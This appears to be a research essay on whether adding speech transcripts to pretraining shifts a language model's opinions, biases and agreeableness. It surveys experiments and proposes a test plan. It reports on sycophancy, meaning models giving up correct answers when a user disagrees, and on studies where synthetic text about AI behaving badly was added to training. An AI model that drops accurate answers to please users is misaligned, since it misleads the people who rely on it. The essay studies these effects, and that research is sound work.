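Informal text may shift some of a model's opinions more than edited text does. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes two small models that were trained further on left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. In one of them, RoBERTa, the Reddit posts moved the score for social values by an average of 1.60, compared with 0.64 for news. News had a larger effect on the score for economic values, moving it by 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Reddit posts. Most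 of the shifts were small, and Reddit posts are only a rough stand-in for speech.

A stronger experiment comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 13B, which had little Chinese text in its training data, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
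- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- random web pages

Each version then went through standard English-language post-training. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no change). The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. Because the unscripted news matched the scripted articles in topic and date, the difference in their effects probably reflects how the articles presented events rather than which events they covered. A study of podcasts could use the same kind of matched control.

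*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour instead of opinions, using models trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. For two of the models, roughly 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

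| Added text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not extend to them. Tice and colleagues had only one run of each model, so the 6-point rise could partly be chance, but the 36-point fall is much too large for chance to explain.

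### How much carries over to a small share of speech

The 1% in that experiment is about twice the share of YouTube transcripts in the Common Pile, and more than 25 times the share that a million hours of speech would make up in a training run the size of Qwen3's. The documents were also unusually closely matched to the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 of each kind for every scenario they targeted, and the documents described AI systems, the role the model had to play in the test. A transcript of a podcast host talking about football is much less likely to change how a model behaves as an AI assistant.

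Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested how the effect depends on the amount of text. They took a partly trained model, gave copies of it 500 million more tokens from different sources, then put them all through the same post-training. The last step of post-training made every copy refuse fewer harmful requests. When the added text equalled about 1% of the earlier training, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy given ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one given text about safety. The effect of the added text almost disappeared when it equalled a few hundredths of a percent.

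A million hours of transcripts would make up about 0.04% of a large training run, and Lu and colleagues found almost no effect at proportions in that range. The safety text also had its effect only when it came last in training, whereas developers normally mix transcripts in with the rest of the data.

The share of the whole corpus can be misleading, though. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open dataset matched state-coordinated news, but that the share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Transcripts could be similarly concentrated, so any effect on opinions is more likely to show up on subjects that people rarely write about, such as a county election or a small church, than on abortion or immigration.

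### Tracing opinions back to the training text

Another approach is to compare the opinions in a model's training data with those in its answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They classified samples of the training documents by political leaning, measured the documents' stances on eight policy issues, and asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements. To reduce the effect of wording, they collected 2,160 answers to each statement.

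Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining data. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the data and the models was 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3 before any post-training.

This correlation doesn't show which text a model got its opinions from. The stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would match a dataset it never trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish causation. The result also reveals very little about transcripts. Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes YouTube subtitles, but they make up only about 0.4% of the data, and Pythia was the only model whose correlation was not statistically significant.

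Experiments that remove a source from the training data give better evidence of what that source causes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models, each trained on a different mixture, using two tests of whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. In the model trained without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to neutral on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions. Across ten runs of another model that differed only in their random starting point, scores for a single type of stereotype varied by as much as 19 points. With only one model per mixture, the gender result could therefore be due to chance, and comparing a single pair of models trained with and without podcasts would have the same weakness.

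Yahia and colleagues also found that models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when its key words appeared together more often in the training data, and that this pattern emerged early in pretraining. If speakers in podcasts often mention a group and a trait together, a model could learn the association even if no speaker states it as an opinion.

### Whether agreeable hosts make agreeable assistants

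Two recent studies have followed sycophancy through training, with partly conflicting results. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from the end of pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already favoured a claim included in the question, and more strongly when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version changed its answer after this reply more often than the pretrained model it came from.

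Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models and found that most already gave way to users before post-training. The difference may come from the method, since Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own factual answers, while Huang and Cai wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. A model may well drop a verdict more easily if it is one it would not have reached itself.

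Huang and Cai's results also suggest that examples of an assistant obeying a user are more likely than interviews to teach a model to give in to an opposing opinion. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion at first made the model reverse its verdict 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. The gap grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps of the developers adding data that included instructions and responses. In Apertus 8B, the gap stayed small until post-training. K2-Horizon 3.7B fits the pattern less neatly, because opposing opinions swayed it from the first checkpoint measured.

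If podcasts affect a model, they seem more likely to affect how much it tends to agree with a claim in the question, since pretraining alone produces that tendency. This is a guess about where to look, because neither study varied the amount of conversation in the data.

### The reply that post-training dominates

The most common objection is that biases from transcripts matter little because post-training is meant to set an assistant's manner and opinions. Bhatia and colleagues provide good evidence for this objection. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two sets of example conversations. Fine-tuning on real conversations between people and a chatbot raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points within the first 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on a synthetic set of instructions barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share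 of supportive ones by 15 points. Later training on people's preferences between answers had little further effect when it used standard data.

The same pretrained model can thus end up expressing quite different opinions. But Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so they can't say how much of its influence remained.

In experiments that varied both pretraining and fine-tuning, some of the effect of pretraining persisted after fine-tuning. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, three times on each model's instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The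 two bases differ in size and design as well as training text, so the text is only one possible reason.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the good examples still had an effect after the models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for good conduct, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a pretraining effect can also reverse after post-training.

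Post-training can reinforce what a model learned in pretraining. Developers often score an assistant's answers during post-training with a reward model, which they build from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when they are fine-tuned on the same amount of data from the same source. If transcripts had shifted a base model's values, a reward model built on it might give higher scores to answers that reflect the shift.

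*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes patterns of internal activity that are linked to particular character traits and form early in pretraining. Adding those patterns to the finished OLMo 3 assistant still changed how strongly it showed the traits. The ability to behave in those ways therefore survives post-training, but this doesn't show that the assistant does so without the added patterns.

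These findings are compatible if post-training mainly changes the behaviour it has examples of. Fine-tuning data contains many conversations about immigration and many examples of how an assistant should end an answer, but probably few examples of which mattress to recommend or whether a local politician is honest. If this explanation is right, obvious podcast habits such as asking people to subscribe should be easy to remove, while associations with brands, people and places should last longer, though nobody has tested this on transcripts.

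### The reply that speech widens the range of people

Another argument for transcripts is that they make a model more representative, because many people who talk on podcasts and in videos would never write an article. This is most convincing for languages and dialects that people rarely write. For opinions, it depends on which recordings the developer chooses. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether transcripts bring a model's answers closer to those of people it would otherwise represent badly.

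Political podcasts could offset some of the left lean in web text, because the charts that Brookings studied had more conservative episodes than liberal ones. The effect would probably be small. In the main pretraining data for OLMo 3, 3.84% of the documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77. If transcripts replaced 1% of the documents, a tenth of the transcripts were political, and conservative ones outnumbered liberal ones by three to one, the ratio would fall to 1.72. If every transcript were political, it would fall to 1.40. The transcripts would also add the opinions of podcast hosts rather than those of conservatives in general.

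Informal speech can also introduce abusive language. BabyLM, a research competition for small models, supplies a training corpus that includes phone calls, everyday British conversation and film subtitles (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) classifies 3.12% of the corpus's sentences as toxic, a higher rate than in the text used to train BERT. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that models trained on the BabyLM corpus sometimes produced hate speech, and that the organisers have released a detoxified version. The corpus also contains stories and old books, and these papers don't separate the effect of the speech from the effect of those texts.

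### "Thanks for watching" from a chatbot

A chatbot in a voice product that writes "thanks for watching" was not necessarily trained on YouTube transcripts. A simpler explanation is that the phrase came from the speech recognizer, which turns the user's words into text before the language model receives them. Recognizers can invent this phrase during a pause. It then appears in the conversation log as something the user said, and the chatbot may answer or repeat it.

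Typed conversations rule out that explanation, but the model could still have learned the phrase from captions that people wrote or from ordinary web pages. Even if the phrase did come from machine transcripts, it would be evidence of what was in the training data, but almost no evidence of whether that data had changed the model's opinions or honesty.

A better test is to give matched models the same typed questions and calculate the probability each assigns to the phrase at the end of an answer. This can detect a difference even if the phrase is too rare to turn up in a few thousand replies.

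### A test plan

A developer can start with a small pilot that adds transcripts only at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout, with bad-choice rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. Transcripts of about 37,500 hours of speech would supply 500 million tokens. Their full runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. At that rate, training on a billion tokens, half transcripts and half ordinary text, should take about 40 chip hours before post-training. Because text at the end of training seems to have an unusually strong effect, finding no effect in the pilot would count against the claim that transcripts change behaviour and values. If the pilot did find an effect, the developer would need to confirm it with transcripts mixed in throughout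 pretraining.

1. Use the matched corpora described for testing abilities.
2. Add two versions that differ in politics, with conservative and liberal shows from the same weeks. An appendix to the Brookings study, which *Persona Perspectives* (2026) cites, sorts the 79 political series by ideology. *Llama meets EU* (2024) describes a similar design, in which researchers fine-tuned a chat model on European Parliament speeches from one party at a time.
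3. Try several shares, such as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%. A real effect should usually grow with the share.
4. Train each version at least four times. In Yahia and colleagues' ten runs, overall stereotype scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so four runs of each version would measure a difference to within about 2 points. For the most variable type of stereotype, the margin would be about 11 points.
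5. Give every version the same post-training, then repeat with a different recipe. Test after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after preference training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a change to the pretraining text made little difference until post-training, when most of the gap appeared. Lu and colleagues' models matched after fine-tuning and diverged only in the next stage.
6. Have people who don't know which model wrote an answer score at least 200 answers from each, and compare their scores with the automatic ones. Language models struggle to identify how podcasts frame their subjects, as Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Listening Between the Lines*, found. An automatic scorer might also mistake a chatty style for confidence.

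With about 2,000 questions per model, a tester could measure the difference between two percentages to within about 3 points, before allowing for variation between runs. Bhatia and colleagues' 50 questions per topic would leave a margin of error of up to 20 points on any one topic, so a tester interested in immigration needs many more questions about it. Each set of questions should include subjects that the transcripts cover but the web hardly does.

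The developer should decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter. If the limit is 5 points, a result counts against a route only if the whole margin of error lies within 5 points of zero. A difference may fail to reach statistical significance just because the test was too small.

| Route | What to compare | Other results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident assertion | Share of wrong answers given without a hedge | Written text on the same subjects has the same effect |
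| Sales talk | Mentions of sponsors, against similar brands that don't advertise | Cutting the advertisements makes no difference |
| Agreement | Push toward a wrong suggestion, and reversals beyond those after a neutral reply | Interviews have no more effect than shows with one speaker |
| Opinions | Share of supportive, neutral and opposed answers | Conservative and liberal shows move the answers in the same direction |
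| Attribution | Share of statements credited to the right speaker | Removing the speaker labels makes no difference |

If an effect appears after pretraining but disappears with either post-training recipe at every transcript share, the transcripts changed the pretrained model, but the claim about finished assistants is wrong for those recipes.
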